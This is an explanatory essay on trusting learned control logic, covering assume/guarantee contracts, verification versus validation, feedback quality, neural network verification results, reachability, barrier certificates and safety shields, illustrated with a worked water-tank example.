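# When learned control logic can be trusted: explicit contracts and reliable feedback

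## What learned control logic, contracts and feedback are

Learned control logic is a decision rule that repeatedly chooses actions and comes from training on data or from an automatic program-writer rather than from an engineer's own design. Such rules can steer aircraft, adjust insulin pumps and approve or decline loans. Whether a rule deserves trust depends largely on having a written contract that specifies precisely what the rule must do and under which assumptions, and feedback that shows promptly and correctly whether the rule did it. Engineers often have both. In medicine, law and finance, the feedback often comes late or competent people disagree about what it means, though individual tasks within those fields differ widely.

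### Policies, controllers and closed loops

A policy, or controller, is a rule that a system applies repeatedly to choose an action based on what it observes. A thermostat has one of the simplest policies. It turns the heater on below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and makes no change in between. The heater warms the room, which changes the sensor's next reading and therefore affects the thermostat's next decision. The controller and environment form a closed loop because each action changes what the controller observes next. An open-loop controller, such as a timer on a heater, acts without feedback from the thing it controls. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) restates this standard distinction.

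A learned controller is a policy obtained by training, usually a neural network. One especially closely studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It observes seven quantities: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). It then picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stores a score for every advisory in every situation and picks the highest. These tables take up more than two gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

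So engineers trained neural networks to approximate the scores, as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes. The resulting design takes up about three megabytes and has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine ranges of time until loss of separation. When the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and the system uses whichever network fits the new situation.

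A synthesised controller is a policy written as a program by an automated search or a language model. The goal dates back to at least 1962, when the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of generating a state machine automatically from a logical specification. A synthesised program may be short enough for an engineer to read line by line, which nobody can usefully do with the weights of 45 networks.

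A loan-approval rule is a less obvious example of a controller. A lender applies it thousands of times, but only approved applicants go on to repay or default. The lender fits the next version of the rule to their records, so the rule's decisions affect the data used to update it. This feedback loop takes months or years, compared with minutes for a thermostat.

### Contracts

The idea of a contract comes from programming. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Floyd-Hoare logic, which attaches two statements to a command: a precondition that must hold before the command runs, and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. Bertrand Meyer turned this into a design method, which *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kg, no more than 2 metres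 in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but has no such obligation if the package weighs, say, 6 kg.

A failed precondition means there is a bug in the calling program, and a failed postcondition means there is a bug in the routine it called. Meyer also rules out hidden clauses, so the routine must deliver the result to any caller that meets every listed condition and cannot add conditions later.

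Preconditions and postconditions suit a routine that starts, runs and ends. A controller keeps running, and its environment acts on it the whole time, so the theory moved from single moments to whole histories. Let M be the set of all possible behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete history of the variables that matter. A contract is a pair (A, G), with A and G both subsets of M. A contains the histories in which the environment does its part (the assumptions), and G contains those in which the component does what it owes (the guarantees). A component with behaviours B satisfies the contract if

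B ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, if every behaviour of the component that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantees. *Pacti* (2023) puts the same condition in words: the component delivers the guarantees whenever it operates in an environment that meets the assumptions.

For a thermostat, A might be that the outside air stays above −15 °C and the windows stay shut, and G that the room stays between 18 and 22 °C from half an hour after switch-on. If it is −20 °C outside, the thermostat satisfies its contract whatever it does. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this explicit by replacing G with the "saturated" form G ∪ (M \ A), which accepts every history that breaks the assumptions. A bad controller can therefore satisfy an impressive-looking contract if the assumptions are narrow enough, so it helps to check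 A before relying on a claim that a controller provably does G.

The same formalism defines when one component can safely replace another. A contract (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁), both in saturated form, if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. This means the replacement must work in every environment the original contract covers and guarantee at least as much. A thermostat that works down to −25 °C and holds the room between 19 and 21 °C can replace the first one, but a thermostat that holds a tighter band and works only above freezing cannot.

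A specification is a precise, checkable statement of required behaviour, and a contract is a specification that states its assumptions explicitly. Benveniste and colleagues report that designers routinely rely on hidden assumptions about other parts of a system, and that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use repeatedly cause failures between manufacturers and their suppliers. Explicit assumptions matter even more when a system has learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a single faithful model of such a system is generally too complex to build and check. Engineers can instead check each component against its own contract, then check that its guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next component. This works only if a signal means the same thing on both sides of an interface. If a vision network's "clear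 road" includes roads with small debris but the braking controller's does not, the car can hit debris even though both components satisfy their contracts.

Contracts can also cover software agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. That guarantee can be checked at every step. Other guarantees, such as "whenever a request arrives, a response eventually follows", may be neither met nor broken halfway through a run, so even with a perfectly precise contract the verdict can come late.

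### Verification and validation

Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks that the specification captures what people need. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 version, in which validation asks "am I building the right product?" and verification asks "am I building the product right?"

An accident in Warsaw shows how far apart the two can be. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed there in a thunderstorm. Its control logic allowed reverse thrust and spoilers (panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels) only after detecting a landing. According to an account from the University of Bielefeld, this required either both main wheels on the ground, or one main wheel on the ground and a wheel turning at the equivalent of at least 72 knots, which seems a sensible guard against reverse thrust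 in mid-air. The crew touched down on one wheel, as was usual in a crosswind, on a runway under 3 mm of water. They landed so lightly that the left landing gear did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing, according to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, and the spoilers and reversers deployed about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and two people died.

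On this account, the logic ran as written, and the fault lay in how the written condition defined a landing. A verifier checking the logic against that condition would therefore have passed it. The faulty definition was one cause among several, as the aircraft also came in fast and with a tailwind. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) argue that the official report's conclusions left out some fundamental causes that its own text mentions.

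The replacement networks for ACAS Xu raise a similar but milder difficulty. In simulation they performed as well as the original table, but matching the table's performance is a different specification from never allowing a near-collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that networks built from an early prototype fail the second specification. Choosing the specification that matters is validation, and no amount of checking against the first one would have revealed this failure.

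*the difference between verification and validation* (2010), a blog post that draws on a question list written for NASA's software-verification facility, calls verification relatively objective and validation extremely subjective. It advises practitioners to forget the distinction and learn the whole toolbox. That advice is reasonable for someone choosing tests but risky for someone reading a claim of proof, because a proof can only settle verification. In a reply to a reader, the author says that failure to validate is the root cause of most software-related accidents, but gives no figures.

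### Four ways feedback can fall short

Feedback on a controller is a judgment of what it did. A verifier is whatever makes that judgment, such as a proof tool, a test, a person or another model. Feedback is crisp when it is prompt and informed observers would not dispute it. It can fall short of this because it is late or wrong, because outcomes are missing, or because people disagree about the standard. People who call feedback "poor" often don't distinguish between these problems.

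Delayed feedback arrives long after the action, when other causes may also have affected the outcome. A borrower who defaults three years into a loan may have been a bad risk from the start, or may have lost a job in the meantime. The outcome itself is still clear, because hardly anyone disputes that the borrower defaulted.

Criminal sentencing is close to the reverse. The sentence is public immediately, and other judges can assess it that day. But a judge who cares most about deterrence and one who cares most about rehabilitation may reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Feedback is contested when competent judges disagree like this because they apply different standards. Waiting does not help much. Data on reoffending arrive years later and are useful to both judges, but they can't determine how much weight reoffending should carry against proportion or mercy.

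Erroneous feedback is a separate problem, because a verdict can be quick, widely agreed on and false. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was known for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them, and each new illness seemed to confirm his skill. An observer who knew about his hands would have disputed the verdict, which is why the definition of crisp feedback requires *informed* observers.

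An outcome is missing when feedback on a decision never arrives. The same article describes a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never learns how the others would have worked out. Lenders and bail judges likewise see outcomes only for the people they lend to or release, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

These faults can occur separately. In a refund task in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026), feedback came either at once or 2 to 20 episodes late and, independently, was either complete or had random gaps. In the main setting, which combined both faults, 273 of 600 outcomes had arrived by the time the experimenters checked. After each action, *CRAFT* (2026), a design for robot agents, gives the learner three separate entries: whether the movement worked, whether the action was acceptable under the site's rules, and whether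 the whole task succeeded. Each entry is true, false or unknown. With a single "failed" signal, the learner could not tell a jammed motor from a forbidden destination, and might learn a false rule from the motor's failure. The robot still learns nothing about actions it did not take, so some outcomes are missing even in this design.

In practice, reducing one fault in feedback can make another worse. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies and compares them on availability (how easily, early and often they can give a verdict) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task). Across four families of verifier, credibility fell as availability rose. A person watching the robot gives a verdict close to the real aim but with considerable effort, whereas a signal from inside the robot's own model takes almost no effort to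 obtain and is only indirectly related to the task. A designer who reduces delay by using a faster proxy may therefore introduce error. The survey also gives reason not to assume that feedback in engineering is clear-cut, since a robot often has to infer from imperfect sensors whether it finished the job.

### When to trust a human expert's intuition

Psychologists worked on a closely related problem before learned controllers were common. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had long studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition was impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

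They settled on two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, or in their term of high validity, meaning that stable relationships exist between cues that someone could in principle identify and the events that follow. Second, the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care could often tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The cues were real, even though the nurses could not at first name them, and the nurses saw many cases. A trader who has a feeling about a stock fails the first condition, because if public information predicted the price, the price would already reflect it.

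An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker, for example, counts as a high-validity environment because good play reliably improves the odds without winning every hand. An expert's own confidence is weak evidence of skill, because a skilled intuition and a lucky guess feel the same to the expert.

### What carries over to machines

Learned control logic also depends on regular patterns, though they can be weaker than the ones people need. No training procedure can extract a pattern that is absent, but where a pattern is faint, algorithms do better than people, largely because they apply it consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly in psychology and medicine. The algorithm was more accurate in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8. The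 tasks were often hard and the algorithms were often wrong too, so a rule can outperform experts and still be too unreliable to use without a check.

Human experts' need for good feedback applies almost fully to learned control logic, and in one respect it is stricter. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building an algorithm include a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. A nurse can learn from an outcome that nobody has defined precisely, but a training procedure needs the outcome as a number or a label, and it will fit a wrong label as readily as a right one.

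Learned controllers differ from human experts mostly in how they practise. A chess master needs something like 10,000 hours, while a learned controller can rehearse in simulation, where every attempt gets immediate feedback and a crash does no damage. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a neural network in a simulator to fly a small aircraft from camera observations, then put it on a real one, which intercepted manoeuvring targets. Simulated practice helps people too. Hogarth and colleagues found that it made their participants' judgements of probability quite accurate, but a controller can do far more of it. For both, the feedback only shows how well they perform in the simulator. In the terms of Hogarth and colleagues, inference is safe when the setting where one learns matches the setting where one acts.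 A larger sample does not repair a systematic mismatch, so a controller can rehearse extensively and still have practised the wrong task.

Human experts still have an advantage over algorithms in noticing that a case is unusual. Kahneman and Klein treat this as a mark of real expertise: some physicians can tell that a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search. A plain neural network produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training, and cannot flag unfamiliar cases unless someone builds in a detector for them. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flight-tested an aircraft whose neural network kept learning in the air. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the problems that emerged. Kahneman and Klein insist on human supervision,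 but they also cite evidence that people grow passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. Another remedy is a shield, a small checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, like the filter that *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) places on the control surfaces of a simulated F-18.

A controller is also easier to assess than a nurse's intuition. Nobody can inspect her intuition directly, so it can be judged only by looking at the environment and her history of learning in it. Engineers can copy a controller, run it a million times and analyse it mathematically. Given a contract, they can sometimes establish that the controller satisfies it before the controller has acted in the world. For machines, a clear contract can therefore partly make up for limited feedback, so any comparison of tasks needs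 to list contracts and feedback in separate columns.

### Tasks, not professions

The table grades single tasks rather than whole fields such as aviation or law, because expertise can vary within a field. Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which sorted occupations by whether experience brought expertise. Test pilots, accountants and livestock judges did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. The table's placements are rough judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

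| Task | Clarity of the contract | Quality of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | High: keep a set distance, given stated limits on how both aircraft fly | Crisp in simulation; real near-collisions are rare |
| Order limits in trading | High: send no order above a set size or price | Crisp: a check can stop the order before it reaches the market |
| Filing deadlines | High in most cases: file by the date that the rules fix | Usually crisp: the filing is on time or late |
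| Insulin dosing, hour by hour | High: keep glucose in a set range, given a working sensor and pump | Prompt, with some sensor error |
| Loan approval | Fairly high: lend to those who will repay, within the law | Clear but delayed; missing for declined applicants |
| Diagnosis | Middling: name the right disease, though some categories are loose | Mixed: a test may settle it in days, or the patient never returns |
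| Sentencing | Low within the range that the statute allows | Prompt but contested |
| Investment advice | Low: "suitable" for this client | Delayed, and hard to tell from luck |

Medicine, law and finance each have one task near the top of the ranking and another near the bottom. A task's grade also depends on which guarantee is meant. Insulin dosing gets its grade for keeping glucose in range tonight. If the guarantee is to prevent nerve damage twenty years from now, the feedback is delayed by decades. A trading system can show within a fraction of a second that an order stayed under its limit, but the firm may not learn whether the limit was sensible until a day of severe market losses.

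## Proofs about controllers and the safeguards around them

A proof that a controller meets its contract covers every case the contract's assumptions allow, while tests cover only the cases someone tried. The proof requires a written model of the environment, and its guarantee holds only where that model is accurate. A water tank is simple enough to show the whole process with arithmetic a reader can check by hand.

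### A tank and its contract

Let x be the water level at the start of a time step and u the amount the controller pumps in during the step. One unit drains out every step, and rain or irregular demand adds or removes a further amount d. The next level is

x' = x + u − 1 + d, with |d| ≤ 0.2.

The level must stay between 1 and 9. To keep x' at or below 9 whatever d turns out to be, the controller has to plan for d = 0.2, which gives x + u − 1 + 0.2 ≤ 9, or u ≤ 9.8 − x. To keep x' at or above 1, it has to plan for d = −0.2, which gives u ≥ 2.2 − x. Together these make the contract

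2.2 − x ≤ u ≤ 9.8 − x.

At level 9 the controller may pump in at most 0.8, and at level 1 it must pump in at least 1.2. This derived requirement concerns only the present action, rather than the future level as the original did, so a tool can check it by examining the controller alone.

### Checking one decision

Single-step verification checks whether any input in a given region can make a controller choose a forbidden action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two approaches. A tool can search the region for an input that produces a forbidden action. Any input it finds is a failure that engineers can study, and if an exhaustive search finds none, the controller is safe across the region. Alternatively, the tool can compute bounds on the network's possible outputs across the region, then check whether those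 bounds exclude the forbidden actions.

At levels from 8.5 to 9, the danger is overflow. The upper limit on the network's output, 9.8 − x, is tightest at level 9, where it equals 0.8. If a tool shows that the output stays in [0.3, 0.7] over this region, then the limit holds throughout, because 0.7 is below 0.8. The highest possible next level is 9 + 0.7 − 1 + 0.2 = 8.9.

If the tool returns [0.3, 1.0] instead, the result is inconclusive. An inflow of 1.0 is harmless at level 8.5, where the limit is 1.3, but could overflow the tank at level 9. The bound does not show which inflow goes with which level. It may also be loose, and the network may never output 1.0.

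A network with two neurons shows where the looseness comes from. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

u = 0.1 + 0.4h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x − 8) and h₂ = max(0, 9 − x).

Over the region, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. Adding the extremes gives [0.3, 1.0]. But h₁ grows as h₂ shrinks, so no level produces both maximums, and the true range is only [0.5, 0.8].

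Splitting the region tightens the bound. For levels from 8.5 to 8.75, the same arithmetic gives [0.55, 0.9], which is below the tightest limit in that range, 1.05. For levels from 8.75 to 9, it gives [0.4, 0.75], which is below the tightest limit of 0.8. Both halves pass, so the network's output stays within the upper limit across the whole region. Better tools often avoid splitting by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of numbers. Here the formula is u = 5.9 − 0.6x, which gives the true range directly.

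### Why exact checking is hard

That formula is exact because both neurons are switched on throughout the region. Once a tool fixes which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, a network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But the number of on/off combinations doubles with each neuron, so each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, with 300 neurons, has 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cannot occur, and good tools rule out huge groups of them together, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

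Marzari and colleagues state that the exact problem is NP-hard, crediting a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues. One way to see why is to encode a logic puzzle in a ReLU network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means setting every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. To rule out values in between, the network also computes a − max(0, 2a − 1) for each variable a, which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

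We call an output forbidden if every clause scores 1 and all of these extra checks score 0. The network can produce a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve all such puzzles, and through them every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a verifier exists. However, this is a worst-case result and implies little about the networks that engineers build.

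### How far the solvers have got

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured practical performance since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track included 3,373 timed questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

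The table gives the winner's results on six of the track's 24 sets of questions.

| Question set | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a neural controller | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard | 27 | 11 | 22 |
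| Traffic-sign recognition | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The control problems in the table have between two and six inputs, and the best tools now settle all of them, but few tools can. On the stability questions, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80, and the next best tool settled nine. A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but could not settle some questions about much smaller classifiers. The organisers had picked those questions from a set of 60,000, partly because they were hard. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the full set unsettled, and 14% for the worst of the six networks.

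Proofs about image classifiers also establish much less than general correctness. They usually show that the label for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. One of the hard classifiers labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66% of the labels both correct and stable under pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. These proofs don't cover pictures outside the test set.

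Verifiers are software and sometimes give wrong answers. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT (which finished fourth), one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. These counts probably miss some false proofs, because the scoring detects a false "safe" verdict only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox's developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound because the tool estimates the range of outputs from sampled points, but the competition still credited it with 204 of them. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof with each "safe" verdict, which others could then check.

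Rounding is a further complication because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks in finite precision. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the network is run in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts can still depend on which software is used. For a controller, the practical remedy is to leave a margin larger than any rounding error.

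### From one decision to every later one

The two-neuron network meets the tank's contract at every level from 1 to 9. After each step the level is still between 1 and 9, so the contract applies again at the next step and the tank stays safe over the long term. Engineers call a set of states that the system never leaves an invariant.

Most systems need more work, because a system can be within its limits but no longer able to stay there. Suppose the tank's pump can slow down by at most 0.5 per step. At level 8.9 with the pump delivering 2, the controller can reduce the inflow only to 1.5, and the next level will be at least 8.9 + 1.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 9.2. The mistake happened earlier, when the controller let the pump run so fast near the top, so blocking only the last unsafe action would come too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues,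 2026) gives the example of a car that is already going too fast to brake before an obstacle.

Closed-loop verification therefore follows sets of states through time. A tool starts with every permitted initial state, computes every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. If the tank starts anywhere from 1 to 9, the two-neuron network brings it to between 7.9 and 8.7 after one step, and between 7.9 and 8.58 after two. The second range lies inside the first, so every later range will too, and the tool can stop with a proof that covers all future time.

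Tools can rarely compute such sets exactly, so they enclose each set in a simpler shape, such as a box, and the excess accumulates. With the crude inflow bound of [0.3, 1.0] for levels from 8.5 to 9, a tool would put the next level between 7.6 and 9.2, although the true range is 8.1 to 8.7, and would carry the inflated range into the following step. A tool may therefore fail to certify a safe controller. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, exact reachability is undecidable: no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

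A system can also become unsafe between steps. If the pump delivers its whole 0.7 units at the start of a step, before any water drains, a tank at level 9 briefly reaches 9.7, even though the equation gives a safe level at the end of the step. Kresse and colleagues handle this by also enclosing every state the system passes through between decisions.

Retraining a controller that fails certification is risky because it changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new faults. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works backwards from a failure to a step where a different action would still have avoided it, then changes the controller's action only in the affected part of the state space. It repaired controllers in simulated adaptive cruise control, docking and driving tasks. It only works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed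 action in each, which ordinary neural networks don't do.

Requirements about behavior over time also need a precise language. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) surveys the usual ones. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so the tank's requirement becomes "always, 1 ≤ x ≤ 9". Signal temporal logic adds time windows and a score for how far a run was from breaking the rule. A run in which the level peaks at 8.7 and never drops below 2 scores 0.3. An operator who tracks this score can see the margin shrinking before anything fails.

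### Certificates

Following sets of states forward becomes expensive when a system has many variables. A certificate is a function whose properties, once checked, prove the system safe without tracing its path. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, define one common type, the barrier function B, by three conditions:

- B is at least zero at every starting state.
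- B is below zero at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is at least zero, the system's motion cannot carry it below zero. B may fall while it is large, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

A system that starts where B is at least zero can then never become unsafe. For the tank, B(x) = (x − 1)(9 − x) works because it is positive between the limits, zero at them and negative outside, and any controller that meets the contract keeps B from going negative.

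A Lyapunov function instead certifies stability, meaning that the system settles down. It acts like a distance from the target that shrinks at every step. Without disturbances, the two-neuron network brings the tank to rest at a level of about 8.17, and above level 8 each step cuts the remaining distance by 60%.

Finding a certificate by hand is much harder for a spacecraft with six variables, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as one. A verifier looks for states where the conditions fail, and the researchers add those states to the training data for the next attempt. But the trained certificate needs its own proof, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification rather than remove it.

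The shift is still useful because one check over the possible states replaces checking an endless sequence of steps. The certificates and stability conditions in the competition were small enough for the best tools to settle, but verification time grows quickly with network size. For a satellite approaching another in orbit, Henzinger and colleagues verified a certificate with two layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds and one with four such layers in 253 seconds. With eight layers of 16 neurons, the tool had produced no answer after two hours.

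### Joining contracts

Most systems have several components. Suppose the tank's level gauge guarantees a reading y within 0.1 of the true level x, assuming its sensor head stays clean. The controller now receives y instead of x, so its limits tighten to 2.3 − y ≤ u ≤ 9.7 − y. Its assumptions are that |d| ≤ 0.2 and that y is within 0.1 of x.

Write (A₁, G₁) for the gauge's contract and (A₂, G₂) for the controller's, both in the saturated form, in which a guarantee counts as met whenever its own assumptions fail. In the theory that Benveniste and colleagues describe, the contract for the two together is

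G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ stands for all the histories outside a set. The combined guarantee is simply that both components meet theirs. The combined assumption is less obvious. A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would ask too much of the outside world, because it would require the world to ensure accurate readings, which is the gauge's job.

The extra term corrects this. If a history has a clean sensor head, disturbances within 0.2 and a reading that is wrong by 0.5, the controller's assumptions fail, but so does the gauge's guarantee. The extra term therefore includes this history, so the environment counts as having met its obligations and the gauge is at fault. If the gauge is accurate but a disturbance is 0.5, both guarantees count as met, the controller's only because its assumption failed. The extra term then does not apply, the history falls outside A, and the environment is at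 fault. The environment only has to provide a clean sensor head and small disturbances.

Combining contracts is harder when the sensor is a learned component. A gauge maker can guarantee an error below 0.1, but a neural network that reads the level from camera images usually has only a statistical record, such as being within 0.1 in 99% of images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends stating this uncertainty in the contract. The set formulas above cannot express percentages, so engineers need a probabilistic version of the theory to combine such contracts.

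### Shields and fallback controllers

Engineers can also check the network's actions one at a time instead of proving anything about the network. A shield for the tank replaces any proposed inflow outside the contract with the nearest value inside it. Suppose the network proposes 1.4 at level 8.9. The limit there is 0.9, so the shield passes on 0.9, and the level reaches 9.0 at worst. The guarantee now depends on the shield and on the tank model with its disturbance bound, but not on the network's size or how well it was trained.

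The Simplex design applies the same idea to whole controllers. A learned controller normally runs the system, and a simpler controller with a safety proof takes over when a monitor detects danger. The tank's fallback could top the level up to 6, using u = max(0, 6 − x). This is safe because from level 6 or below, the next level is between 4.8 and 5.2, and from any higher level the tank drains by 0.8 to 1.2. The fallback may be a poor controller for everyday use, but it should rarely run. With the slow pump, the monitor would have to switch well before level 9, at the edge of the states from which the fallback can recover.

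In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) generated such a fallback automatically. They trained a network to balance an inverted pendulum, then searched for a much simpler program that behaves similarly. One program sets the control action to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. A solver then looked for a barrier function enclosing states from which the program keeps the pendulum upright indefinitely. When the solver could not cover some starting state, the search added another branch to the program to handle it.

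The shield predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state is inside the barrier, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action. In one version, the pendulum had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, with a similar limit on its speed. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone entered the unsafe region 41 times. With the shield it never did, and the shield overrode only 414 of the five million decisions.

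The verified program could have run the system alone, but more slowly. In balancing a pole on a moving cart, the program took an average of 1,913 steps to settle, compared with 681 for the shielded network. In a simplified model of blood glucose in diabetic patients, the network never broke its limit and the shield never intervened. For an 18-variable oscillator, however, the shield intervened 93,703 times and added 21% to the running time, and about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. Many of the interventions occurred because the network kept returning to the edge of the unsafe region, so a high rate of overrides can also be a sign of a poor controller.

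### When some risk is acceptable

The tank's disturbance has a firm limit. If storms of any size were possible, every action would carry some risk of overflow. A classical shield blocks any action that adds any chance of a bad outcome, so it might then block almost every action. A more practical requirement would be to keep the chance of overflow below, say, 1% a year.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields for this kind of requirement are surprisingly hard to build. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of repeated choices with random outcomes.) An existing type, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest available one. This guarantees no overall level of safety, because each permitted action may look reasonable while the risks add up. If a shield allows an extra 0.1% chance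 of disaster at each decision, a hundred decisions can bring the total to about 9.5%.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always enforce a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome without interfering with some acceptable policy. Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry, and in either kind of year a controller can take an action that always causes an overflow. The requirement allows overflow in at most half of all years. A policy that takes the action only in wet years, or only in dry years, is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. In a wet year, the shield has no way to determine what the policy would have done in a dry one. If it allows the action in both kinds of year, it fails to stop the unacceptable policy, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with an acceptable one.

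A designer therefore has to choose which acceptable policies to give up. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst case for branches it cannot observe. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted only the same actions as the classical shield. They also build shields that start strict and gradually allow more actions, using logged histories or experience gathered while running, without exceeding the permitted risk. These were much less restrictive but can need many past histories. All of these shields take the model's probabilities as given, and the probabilities of rare events, such as extreme storms, may be the least reliable numbers available.

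### Does proof only move the risk?

A sceptic could accept every theorem here and still object that proof only moves the risk from the controller to the model and the specification. In the tank example, if the network pumps in 0.7 at level 9, which the contract allows, but the disturbance is 0.5, the next level is 9 + 0.7 − 1 + 0.5 = 9.2 and the tank overflows. The proof is correct, but its assumption that |d| ≤ 0.2 is false, so the guarantee no longer applies. The two-neuron network, which pumps in 0.5 at level 9, would just stay within the limit under the same disturbance, but that doesn't follow from the original proof.

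The same objection applies to published results. Zhu and colleagues tested their shields in simulators built on the same equations as their proofs, so the absence of violations confirms that the software works but is weak evidence that the shields would work on a real pendulum. They also changed the environment in some experiments. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network without a shield failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented every failure and took 581 seconds to build, less than half the time needed to train such a network, but building it required knowing that the pendulum was heavier.

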